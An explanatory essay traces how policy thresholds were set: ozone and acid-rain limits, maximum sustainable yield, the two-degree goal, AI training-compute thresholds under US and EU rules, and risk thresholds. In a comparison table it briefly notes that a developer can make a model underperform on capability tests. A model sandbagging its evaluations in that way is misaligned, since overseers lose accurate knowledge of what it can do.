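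The commercial motive does not explain the timing very well. DuPont had known about the expensive substitutes since the late 1970s and had stopped funding research on them in the early 1980s. Scientists contributed to all three changes between then and 1986: the discovery of the ozone hole, the company's own forecast and the growing likelihood of strict American regulation. Profit explains better why DuPont wanted an international agreement, and a slow one. Its officials preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, adds that the problem suited a technical solution, which gave a large role to the companies that could develop one. Regulators could hardly ban the chemicals without a replacement, which no company would invest in without the prospect of a ban.

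The United States put pressure on other governments as well as persuading them. In 1987 senators introduced bills that threatened to restrict imports from countries without comparable controls. When Senator John Chafee asked Benedick at a hearing whether his bills had helped the negotiations, Benedick said that they had. Haas notes that luck also helped. A small committee of past, present and future chairmen of the European environment ministers drafted the European Community's position, and Britain, which was reluctant, was not on it at the time. Britain could still block a decision in the full committee.

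The 50 per cent cut was a compromise between negotiators rather than a figure derived from atmospheric science, and it was far below the EPA's 85 per cent. The Americans had first asked for CFCs to be almost eliminated, and the Europeans for little more than a cap on production. Parson summarises an argument that this sort of bargaining favoured strict controls, because supporters could open with extreme demands and retreat from them, while opponents could not ask for anything weaker than the status quo. In June 1990, after new measurements and DuPont's decision to stop production, governments agreed in London to end the use of CFCs.

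### Critical loads

European governments began negotiating over acid rain before they had any such way of measuring success. In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén wrote in a newspaper that sulphur from foreign chimneys was acidifying Scandinavian rain and lakes. Most Western officials thought sulphur dioxide was a local nuisance that taller chimneys would solve. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) describes how a Swedish delegate won over a sceptical committee by pointing out that fallout from Chinese nuclear tests had already crossed continents. A joint study by 11 countries confirmed in 1977 that sulphur crosses borders, and a treaty followed in 1979. In 1985 a group of countries promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. This target was simple and the same for every country, but it was not based on how much sulphur a lake or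 forest could tolerate.

Scientists working for the Nordic governments defined an alternative in 1986, and workshops in Germany and Sweden refined it in March 1988, according to Umweltbundesamt (2016), Germany's environment agency. A **critical load** is the largest amount of a pollutant that can fall on an ecosystem each year without probable long-term harm. Soils can neutralise some acid because weathering rock releases minerals such as calcium. The calculation is a kind of annual budget:

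critical load = minerals from weathering + minerals from the air − minerals that trees take up + acid that can drain away without harm

Thin soil over granite has a low critical load, and soil over limestone has a high one. *The use of critical loads in emission reduction agreements in Europe* reports that most of the sensitive areas are in northern and central Europe.

Suppose that 1,200 units of sulphur fall each year on one square of the map and that its critical load is 400. The gap is 800 units. To close 60 per cent of it, governments must cut deposition by 480 units, to 720. A uniform 30 per cent cut in emissions would leave 840 units if deposition fell in proportion. The next table adds two other squares.

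| Map square | Deposition now | Critical load | Allowed after a uniform 30% cut | Allowed after closing 60% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin soil, heavy pollution | 1,200 | 400 | 840 | 720 |
| Thin soil, light pollution | 600 | 400 | 420 | 480 |
| Soil on limestone, heavy pollution | 1,200 | 1,500 | 840 | 1,200 |

The uniform cut requires the third square to improve even though its soil can already cope, and does too little for the first. Closing the gap directs effort to where it does most good. It also gives countries different obligations, because sulphur that lands on Swedish granite may come from a British or Polish chimney. Modellers traced sulphur between countries in tables that became known as "blame matrices". They then used a computer model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), an East-West research centre near Vienna, to search for the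 cheapest set of national cuts that would achieve a given result everywhere.

In 1988 the parties to the 1979 treaty decided to base their next negotiations on critical loads. Each country was to map its own, using manuals that the Netherlands prepared. Grennfelt and colleagues think the international network of mapmakers was crucial to getting the concept accepted. Governments that had drawn the maps themselves could not easily dismiss them as foreign propaganda. The IIASA model became the official model for the sulphur protocol signed in Oslo in 1994.

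Complete protection was out of reach, because even the best available equipment would have left some squares above their critical loads. Governments therefore had to choose what percentage of the gap to close, and they settled on 60 after the modellers calculated what different percentages would cost. The maps gave no reason to stop at that figure. In this example, every additional ten percentage points would remove another 80 units, and 720 does not mark a threshold for the soil. Governments then bargained over the national totals. Britain promised to cut its 1980 emissions by 50 per cent by 2000 and by 80 per cent only in 2010, although the 60 per cent plan had implied a cut of nearly 80 per cent by 2000. In terms of the four levels of adoption, experts supplied the definition and the measure, and governments decided how strong a duty to base on them.

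Critical loads reflected experts' judgements about what to protect as well as measurements. Aluminium in acid soil damages roots, and experts had to decide how much damage counted as harm. Each map square was 150 kilometres wide and contained many soils, so mapmakers normally used the load that would protect 95 per cent of the ecosystems in it. They had therefore accepted a risk to the other 5 per cent before any diplomat saw the map. These choices were reasonable, and the manuals stated them openly.

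Of the four environmental concepts, critical loads has the most clearly documented adoption. Scientists published the definition in 1986, the parties formally chose it two years later, and the protocol applied it. In work on the European Union's acid rain policy, reviewed by Cross, the political scientist Anthony Zito found that experts were more likely to have influence early in policymaking. The 1994 bargaining fits that finding. But much of the account above comes from insiders. Its lead author, Peringe Grennfelt, was an editor of the 1988 workshop report that set out the concept.

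The effect of critical loads on the lakes is harder to establish. European emissions of sulphur dioxide have fallen by at least 80 per cent since their peak in the 1980s, and AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* credits the maps with an important part in the negotiations. But emissions in Eastern Europe did not start to fall substantially until communist industry collapsed around 1990. Critical loads have since lost their central place. A single scale was enough for sulphur, which had one main effect, but nitrogen oxides have several, so the 1999 protocol needed a more elaborate model. When governments revised that protocol in 2012, they were more concerned about deaths from air pollution than about acid soil.

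### Maximum sustainable yield

Carmel Finley, an American historian of science, found that events in fisheries happened in a different order from the usual account, in which scientists discover how many fish people can safely catch and governments then adopt the answer.

**Maximum sustainable yield** is the largest catch that a fish stock can replace every year, for ever. In the simplest model, a stock of *N* tonnes grows each year by

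growth = *r* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*)

where *K* is the largest stock the sea can support and *r* is the rate at which a very small stock would grow. Growth is zero when there are no fish and again when the sea is full, and it is greatest halfway between, when *N* = *K*/2. Putting *K*/2 into the formula gives *r* × *K*/2 × 1/2, or *rK*/4.

A fish stock with a carrying capacity (*K*) of 100,000 tonnes and an intrinsic growth rate (*r*) of 0.4 a year has a maximum sustainable yield of 0.4 × 100,000 ÷ 4 = 10,000 tonnes a year. It produces this yield when the stock is at 50,000 tonnes.

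| Stock (tonnes) | Annual growth (tonnes) | Change after a catch of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 3,600 | −6,400 |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 40,000 | 9,600 | −400 |
| 20,000 | 6,400 | −3,600 |

An annual catch of 10,000 tonnes brings a large stock down to 50,000 tonnes, where it can stay. If one bad year pushes the stock below that, the same catch makes it shrink, slowly at first and then faster. Biologists cannot observe the stock's maximum growth rate, *r*, or its unfished size, *K*, directly, so they have to estimate them from past catches. If *r* is really 0.3, the maximum sustainable catch is 7,500 tonnes, and a fleet that takes 10,000 will eventually destroy the stock.

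In *All the Fish in the Sea* (2011), Finley traces the policy to a January 1949 State Department document by Wilbert Chapman, the department's adviser on fisheries. Chapman presented the largest sustainable catch as the aim of American policy and illustrated it with a smooth curve, but gave no equation. The paper usually cited for the theory is by Milner Schaefer, a biologist who worked for an international tuna commission. It appeared in 1954, when the United States had already been promoting the aim for five years, and showed how to estimate the peak of the curve from records of catches and fishing effort. Other standard models of fish stocks date from the same decade.

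Finley explains the early date by American interests. Californian boats caught tuna off Latin America, where Chile and Peru claimed the sea out to 200 nautical miles in 1947, while American salmon fishermen in Alaska wanted to keep the Japanese out. Chapman's principle helped both groups. Under it, a coastal state had no good reason to restrict foreign boats until scientists could show that a stock had passed its peak, and any fish that nobody caught were wasted. But where a fishery was already taking the maximum, as the United States said of its salmon, newcomers could reasonably be expected to stay away. A 1952 treaty between the United States, Canada and Japan followed this second argument. An international conference in Rome in 1955 supported the aim of the largest sustainable catch, and a UN convention on fishing used similar language in 1958.

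Finley's argument needs qualifying, because the idea was older than 1949 and an expert did supply it. In the 1930s the Norwegian biologist Johan Hjort and the British biologist Michael Graham had both written about the stock size that gives the best lasting catch, and Graham had used the same S-shaped growth curve. Chapman was himself a fisheries scientist who came to the State Department from the University of Washington. Finley does show that the government made the concept a rule before anyone had a tested way to find the number, and chose it largely because it suited American fleets. That makes it another case of the justification that Dunlop describes.

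The order of events also affected who had the burden of proof. When a rule permits fishing until science shows harm, uncertainty favours the fishing fleets. Scientists grew unhappy with the concept of maximum sustainable yield, and in 1977 the Canadian biologist Peter Larkin published a mock epitaph for it. Five years later, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea required coastal states to keep stocks at levels that could produce that yield, with allowances for economic and environmental factors. Maximum sustainable yield is still a legal standard, although many fisheries managers now treat it as a limit to stay below.

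### Two degrees

The two-degree limit in climate policy began even more casually. In papers written in 1975 and 1977, the economist William Nordhaus suggested keeping global temperature within the range of natural variation. He wrote that a rise of more than two or three degrees Celsius would take the climate outside anything observed in several hundred thousand years. He called his method of setting this standard "deeply unsatisfactory". The 1975 paper came from IIASA, the institute whose model was later used in the acid rain talks.

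Advisory bodies gave the idea more weight. *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* (Franz, 1997) examines how a 1985 scientific meeting in Villach, Austria, helped bring climate change to governments' attention. An international advisory group grew out of that meeting, and in 1990 the Stockholm Environment Institute published the group's proposed limits. The group warned that ecosystems might respond rapidly and unpredictably above one degree of warming. It set two degrees as an upper limit, beyond which the risk of grave damage would rise quickly. Governments later adopted the two-degree limit.

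In 1995 the German government's advisory council on global change (WBGU) came closer to deriving a two-degree limit. It estimated that the world's average temperature had been about 16.1 degrees in the warmest part of the recent geological past, and added a margin of half a degree to set a maximum of 16.6. The average in 1995 was about 15.3, which left room for 1.3 degrees of further warming. The world had already warmed by roughly 0.7 degrees since before the industrial era, so the limit on total warming was 2.0 degrees. The past temperatures were scientific estimates, but the half-degree margin was a choice. With no margin the limit would have been 1.5 degrees, and with a margin of one degree it would have been 2.5.

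European Union environment ministers adopted the limit in June 1996. They declared that average temperatures should not rise more than two degrees above the pre-industrial level, and that carbon dioxide concentrations below 550 parts per million should therefore guide efforts to cut emissions. The second part was a proxy, like the magnitude of a nuclear test, and it needed a conversion:

warming = *S* × log₂(concentration ÷ 280)

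Here 280 parts per million is the pre-industrial concentration, and *S* is the eventual warming from doubling it. At 550 the logarithm is 0.97. The best estimate of *S* from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, was then 2.5 degrees, with a range of 1.5 to 4.5. A concentration of 550 would therefore mean about 2.4 degrees of warming, with a range of 1.5 to 4.4. At the best estimate, the ministers' two numbers were compatible only if "below 550" meant well below it.

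The limit then spread from the EU to the rest of the world. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 referred to "the scientific view" that warming should stay below two degrees, and the UN climate conference at Cancún formally adopted the goal in 2010. In 2015 the Paris Agreement committed countries to hold warming "well below" two degrees and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5.

It is debatable whether scientists ever agreed that two degrees was a safe limit. The IPCC has described the effects of various levels of warming, but its job is to inform governments, not to choose their goals, and it never recommended two degrees. The climate scientist Reto Knutti and his colleagues wrote in 2016 that no scientific assessment had clearly defended two degrees as safe. They argued that any limit has to rest on a judgement about which losses are acceptable and to whom. In 2014 David Victor and Charles Kennel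 had already urged governments to drop the goal. They thought it was unachievable in practice, and that average surface temperature was a poor measure of the strain on the climate because most of the extra heat goes into the oceans.

Supporters reply that the number is not arbitrary, because some large changes, such as the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, become much more likely somewhere around two degrees, even if nobody can name the exact point. Carlo Jaeger and Julia Jaeger offered a different defence in 2011. They observed that policymakers had treated two degrees as a scientific result while scientists had treated it as a political matter. In their view it works best as a focal point, Schelling's term for a solution that people choose because each expects the others to choose it too. Two people who lose each other in a city may both go to the main station, though no theory makes it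 the right place. A round number that everyone already knows can coordinate governments in the same way, while a better-founded figure such as 1.8 or 2.3 degrees might not.

The Jaegers' explanation fits the spread of the two-degree limit after 1996 better than its origin, since the advisers who first proposed it were trying to describe a danger. It also does not easily explain why governments departed from the focal point in Paris. Small island states, which expected to lose land and in some cases their whole territory to rising seas, had campaigned for 1.5 degrees for years. A UN review with scientific experts had strengthened their case in 2015 by concluding that two degrees was not a safe limit. Governments wrote 1.5 degrees into the agreement and asked the IPCC to report on what that much warming would do and how emissions would have to fall to prevent more, and the report appeared in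 2018.

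## Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training an AI model, above which legal duties apply. In July 2023, a group of researchers mentioned 10^26 operations as an example of where a regulator might set one. Less than four months later, President Biden signed an executive order that contained the same figure. That December, EU legislators agreed on a threshold one-tenth as high. By comparison, the two-degree limit on global warming took 35 years to get from an economist's paper to a decision of the UN climate conference.

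### Why researchers proposed training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out a detailed case for using training compute. Heim and Koessler worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had led the July 2023 paper on frontier AI. Their main reasons were that more compute tends to produce more capable models, and that developers know how much they will use before there is a model to test, because they plan and pay for the training run in advance. Compute is also easy to calculate and hard to game. A company can make a model do badly on a test, but if it cuts training compute without improving its methods, it gets a weaker model. Outsiders can check the figure too, since a cloud provider can tell how many chips a customer rented and for how long without seeing the model or its data. And because large training runs are expensive, a threshold places the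 burden on rich companies and spares universities and small firms.

Calculating a training run's total compute requires only the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. For example, a company might have 10,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. This useful rate is lower than the manufacturer's peak figure because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

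10,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

The company would need 100,000 chips to perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They assumed a low rental price and counted only the final training run, excluding staff costs. The European Commission has put the cost of a 10^25 run higher, at tens of millions of euros.

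*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The rule gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a more detailed count gave 4.06 × 10^25. When researchers have to guess some of the inputs, estimates based on chips and estimates based on model size still usually agree to within a factor of two. The largest training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a twofold error equals about half a year's growth. Training compute can be measured much more accurately than seismologists could measure the yield of Soviet nuclear tests. Inferring a model's danger from its training compute is less reliable.

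### A filter for closer scrutiny

Heim and Koessler called compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because the two are linked only through a series of inexact relationships. More compute tends to produce lower "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but a particular ability can appear suddenly, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. The risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

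Heim and Koessler concluded that a compute threshold should only select models for closer examination. Developers would then test those models for dangerous abilities, and the results would determine which safeguards the law required. If a model turned out to be harmless, its developer could drop any precautions it had taken. They also argued that a crude measure should trigger only provisional duties that are cheap to meet, and that stricter duties call for a higher threshold.

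Other regulators use rough filters in this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the risk closely only if it does. EU law requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks to society.

Heim and Koessler compared compute with several alternatives. Most are closer to what regulators care about, but they are available too late or cost too much to serve as a first filter.

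| Measure | Relation to danger | Main drawback as a first filter |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loose | Models with equal compute can differ greatly in danger |
| Capability tests | Closer | Testers need a trained model, which its developer can make underperform |
| Effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms | Depends on the performance test behind it | Researchers have no agreed method, and outsiders may need company secrets |
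| Risk estimates | The most direct | History offers little data, so experts have to rely on judgement |
| Number of users | Indicates how far harm could spread | Nobody knows it until after release |

### Where the numbers came from

In an appendix, "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety," the July 2023 paper that defined frontier AI models, says a regulator could treat any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 operations, as potentially dangerous. It also suggests using the number as an exemption, so that small developers and academics below it would know that the rules did not apply to them. It estimates that a training run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more. The paper makes no definite recommendation and warns that better algorithms would make a fixed figure outdated.

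Executive Order 14110 used compute thresholds as a stopgap. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies had to report and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary did so, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 in less than 12 days. The 10^26 threshold was meant for future models, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it.

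The evidence that the drafters took 10^26 from the researchers is suggestive at best. The dates fit, and the number could have reached the drafters through a think tank with which two of the paper's authors were affiliated, which wrote to the White House science office that same month. But a matching power of ten is much weaker evidence than a matching phrase, because anyone who wanted a round number just above the largest existing models could have arrived at 10^26 independently. The section of the order that sets the figure gives no reason for it. The appendix has no separate number for biological models, so the drafters must have found at least that one elsewhere. Heim and Koessler were unsure that a compute threshold makes sense in biology, where the quality of the data matters more.

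The origin of the EU's 10^25 threshold is even less clear. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament added one, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Legislators described the figure in *Recital 111* of the Act as an "initial threshold" that should change with the technology. The Commission has said the aim was to capture the most advanced models. Neither the recital nor the Commission's explanation identifies who proposed the number or what alternatives legislators considered. Erben and colleagues, writing for the Commission's own research centre, could say only that legislators had "likely" chosen it to match the best models at the time of drafting.

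That explanation fits what researchers knew about those models. By July 2024 one developer had officially reported that a model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had crossed 10^25, and researchers estimated that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra had too. The Joint Research Centre began studying the chapter's technical details only after the political agreement of December 2023. As with maximum sustainable yield, governments made the rule before settling how to apply it. But the centre had been advising on the Act since 2020, so its scientists may have had an earlier role.

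There is clear evidence that experts later helped decide how to apply the European threshold, but no comparable evidence that they chose it. Between September 2024 and June 2025, a pool of 15 outside experts worked on these questions with the centre and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that their work informed its guidelines for developers.

The federal reporting duty ended when the order was revoked in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois later wrote its threshold of 10^26 operations into their laws. The three states thus made permanent a number that federal officials had meant to use only until they had something better. New York copied the number from California, whose reasons for choosing it are harder to trace. The Jaegers' explanation of the two-degree limit probably applies here too. Legislators have a reason to choose a number they know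 companies and other governments already use, because they would have to defend a new one.

### What happens when a developer crosses the line

Executive Order 14110 required companies above the compute threshold to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of any tests in which people tried to make it do something dangerous. The order did not require them to run such tests or to fix what they found, although Heim and Koessler thought that a company with no test results to report would look irresponsible.

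The EU's threshold creates a rebuttable presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is as capable as the most advanced models, and the law therefore classes it as a model with systemic risk. The Commission does not have to prove this first, but the developer can try to disprove it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft.

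Lawyers can dispute how much crossing the EU's compute threshold proves. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the threshold creates a presumption only about a model's capability, while the Act defines systemic risk separately and requires both. If courts accepted this, a developer could avoid the extra duties by showing either that its model was not among the most capable or that the model's capabilities did not create systemic risk.

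The Commission can also designate a model that is below the compute threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 operations. The table shows how the rules apply to ESM3, Llama 3.1 405B and a hypothetical larger model.

| Model | Training compute | US order, while in force | EU AI Act | California and New York laws |
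|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3 | 10^24 | Report, if its data count as mainly biological sequences | No presumption, but the Commission may designate it | Not a frontier model |
| Llama 3.1 405B | About 4 × 10^25 | No duty | Presumption of high capability, with all the duties unless the developer rebuts it | Not a frontier model |
| Invented general model | 2 × 10^26 | Report | Same as for Llama 3.1 405B | Frontier model |

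The EU attached heavier duties to a lower compute threshold than the United States did, contrary to Heim and Koessler's advice that stricter duties need a higher threshold. They nevertheless judged that both governments were using compute mostly as they recommended, partly because the EU's codes of practice could vary the safeguards according to test results. That judgment is generous, because the EU law requires every developer above the threshold to reduce its model's risks unless it can rebut the presumption.

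### Objections and replies

Sara Hooker, who co-wrote the July 2023 paper, became a prominent critic of compute thresholds. In 2024 she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had identified real difficulties but had overlooked that thresholds are meant only as an initial filter.

Algorithmic progress is the difficulty researchers discuss most. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year, 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, and 3.7 × 10^24 in the third year, well below even the EU's threshold.

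Heim and Koessler answered that regulators need not lower the threshold at the same speed, because society may also become better at defending itself, and a lower threshold would cover startups and universities. Erben and colleagues added that developers have tended to use their savings to build bigger models, so the most advanced models stay above the threshold.

These replies work if the threshold is meant to find the most advanced models, in which case it has to rise. When training runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold set at ten times the largest run is overtaken in about 20 months. But if the threshold is meant to find every model that could help someone build a weapon, it has to fall as methods improve. The British government's two definitions of frontier AI differed in the same way, since one was based on danger and the other on comparison with the best models of the day. More research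 on algorithms will not settle which purpose a government should choose.

The EU threshold and the American order also left out the computation that a model uses after training. A model can give better answers if it writes out a long chain of reasoning, or produces a hundred answers and picks the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability which would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation on each question.

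In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that improvements made after the main training run could have as much effect as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They thought this was too little for a small model to overtake one several generations ahead, and that a tenfold safety margin in the threshold might account for it. Their argument has held up poorly. In 2025 Heim and his co-authors on the European study conceded that the link between compute and capability had weakened, citing OpenAI's o1, which uses extra computation to reason before it answers.

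Heim also changed his advice on what to count. In 2024 he and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20 per cent of the training budget for its R1 model on later stages. The 2025 study recommended counting, by default, all computation that directly changes the parameters of the released model. This recommendation is closer to the EU's approach, which already included fine-tuning, but it still leaves out the computation a model uses to answer questions. Ansari concludes that thresholds remain a "useful pre-screen" but cannot regulate what happens after training.

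Developers can also stay below a compute threshold by distilling a small model from a larger one. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that distillation, fine-tuning and specialised small models could quickly make compute a poor proxy for risk. They wrote for a Brussels think tank whose project was supported by Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest in the rules. The think tank states that its sponsors are not responsible for the content.

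Someone has to train the large model first, and that run will probably cross the threshold, but the small model may belong to a different company. EU legislators included the computation used to generate synthetic training data in a model's total, so the small model's total covers the large model's work in writing examples, but the recital does not settle whether it also covers the large model's own training. The Commission can still designate the small model individually, which would not be possible under a law that relies on compute alone.

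Critics also call the numbers arbitrary, and in one sense they are right, because nothing special happens to a model when its training passes 10^25 operations. The 60 per cent target for acid rain was arbitrary in the same sense. An arbitrary threshold is easier to defend when crossing it only means filing a report than when it brings costly duties that the developer can avoid only by proving they should not apply.

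Enforcement also depends largely on what developers choose to declare. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical means of checking these figures. Erben and colleagues suggest asking developers for two separate estimates and comparing them. They also recommend investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, and protecting employees who expose false figures.

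### The dispute over the European figure

By the summer of 2025 several governments and experts wanted the EU to change its threshold, but for different reasons. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a rule it can issue without reopening the law. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September.

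In October Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They argued that 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and that regulators had the staff to examine only a few. They wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide for planning an office.

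The study also covers a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. This would make it hard for developers to plan, and a leading company could shift the threshold for its rivals through what it chose to disclose.

In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April the Commission still had not committed to an update, and tens of models were about to exceed the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

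Counts of models above 10^25 are unreliable because many companies do not publish their training compute. Tech Jack Solutions, a company blog, reported that the research institute Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by 8 May 2026, up from about 12 in late April. Developers are unlikely to have trained 18 such models in two weeks, so the increase more likely reflects revised estimates or a mistake in the earlier figure. "More than 30" is best read as a rough minimum.

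On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each model on the May count. Ansari still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force in September, so the Commission had begun enforcement with the number that legislators chose in 2023.

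## Risk thresholds

A compute threshold identifies AI models that deserve closer scrutiny, but someone must then decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to release. The most direct basis for that decision is a **risk threshold**, a limit on the probability and severity of harm taken together. For example, a government might reject any model with more than a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people.

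A **capability threshold** is a specified model ability that triggers extra safeguards, such as guiding a biology student through making a dangerous virus. Testers can look for that ability without estimating how many people might die. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also defines a "red line", an ability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards the developer adds. Official texts on AI often refer to risk, but none of the main ones sets a maximum probability of harm.

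### Why a rare disaster may count for more than its average

A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths amounts to 0.1 expected deaths a year, the same as a staircase that kills one person every ten years on average. If only averages mattered, a regulator would spend the same amount to remove either hazard.

Many regulators would spend more to prevent the larger of two rare disasters, even when both have the same expected death toll. Dutch planners long used a guideline for hazardous plants that limited the yearly chance of an accident killing at least 10 people to 1 in 100,000. For 100 deaths the limit was 1 in 10 million, and for 1,000 deaths 1 in a billion. Each tenfold rise in deaths cut the permitted probability a hundredfold. A plant with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people would exceed the limit by a factor of 100,000, although its expected toll is one-tenth of a death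 a year.

One argument for this extra caution is that a count of deaths leaves out much of the damage. An accident that kills 1,000 people at once can overwhelm hospitals, empty a region and turn the public against a whole industry. The average is also much less certain for rare accidents than for common ones such as falls on stairs, because nobody can watch a plant for 10,000 years. If there is an even chance that the true probability is 1 in 1,000 a year rather than 1 in 10,000, the expected toll rises from 0.1 to 0.55 deaths a year. The risk also adds up across plants. Even at 1 in 10,000, if a regulator licenses 100 plants and each runs for 30 years, the chance of at least one such accident is about 26 per cent.

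The argument against giving extra weight to disasters that kill many people is that a death is no worse for the victim when 999 other people die too, and that money spent on preventing a rare disaster might save more lives if it were spent on preventing falls on stairs. This argument is good if deaths are the only harm, but weaker if the disaster would also do lasting damage to the survivors' society.

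### Aviation and nuclear power

Aviation has the best-known risk threshold. As OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators worked this out from accident records. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one in 10 million. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this kind, so they divided by 100 to get one in a billion.

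No manufacturer can directly test for a failure rate of one in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If each of two independent hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation is accurate only if the systems fail independently, and a single explosion could cut both sets of pipes.

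In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than a tenth of one per cent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. That is hard to calculate for each plant, so officials also use a limit on serious damage to a reactor's core, of about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. They derived this proxy from the stated risk to people and can compare it with experience. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and at least five large cores have melted, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is higher than the American limit, although most of those reactors were in other countries.

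In early 2025 the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute brought together people from both industries and AI developers at a summit in Paris. According to the OECD, some participants doubted that anyone could set similar numbers for AI, because there are few past incidents and a general-purpose model can cause harm in too many ways. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began discussing thresholds. But nuclear engineers could calculate risk from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, and nobody has comparable data for the components of a language model.

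### What an AI risk estimate would involve

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people a year seriously try to make a virus that would kill 1,000 people. Without AI, each has a 1-in-10-million chance of success, so the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 100,000. A new model raises each person's chance to 1 in 100,000, so the yearly chance becomes 1 in 1,000. If the government's limit is 1 in 10,000, that is ten times the limit.

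If safeguards prevent 95 of the 100 from getting any help from the model, the yearly chance falls to about 1 in 17,000, which is within the limit. If 500 people try and the safeguards still stop 95 per cent, the chance rises to about 1 in 3,400, which is above the limit again.

The model's ability was the same in all three cases. A capability threshold covers whether the model can help, but not how many people will try, how well the safeguards work or how many deaths are acceptable. Its great advantage is that testers can measure capability, whereas every figure in the example would be a guess in practice. Two reasonable experts might differ by a factor of 100.

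### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

In May 2023 Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill in cyberattacks or deception. The co-authors included staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center was already running such tests. Several of them, including Markus Anderljung, Jess Whittlestone and Divya Siddarth, also worked on the July 2023 paper that defined frontier AI. Shevlane and colleagues described extreme risks by their scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths, and gave no probability.

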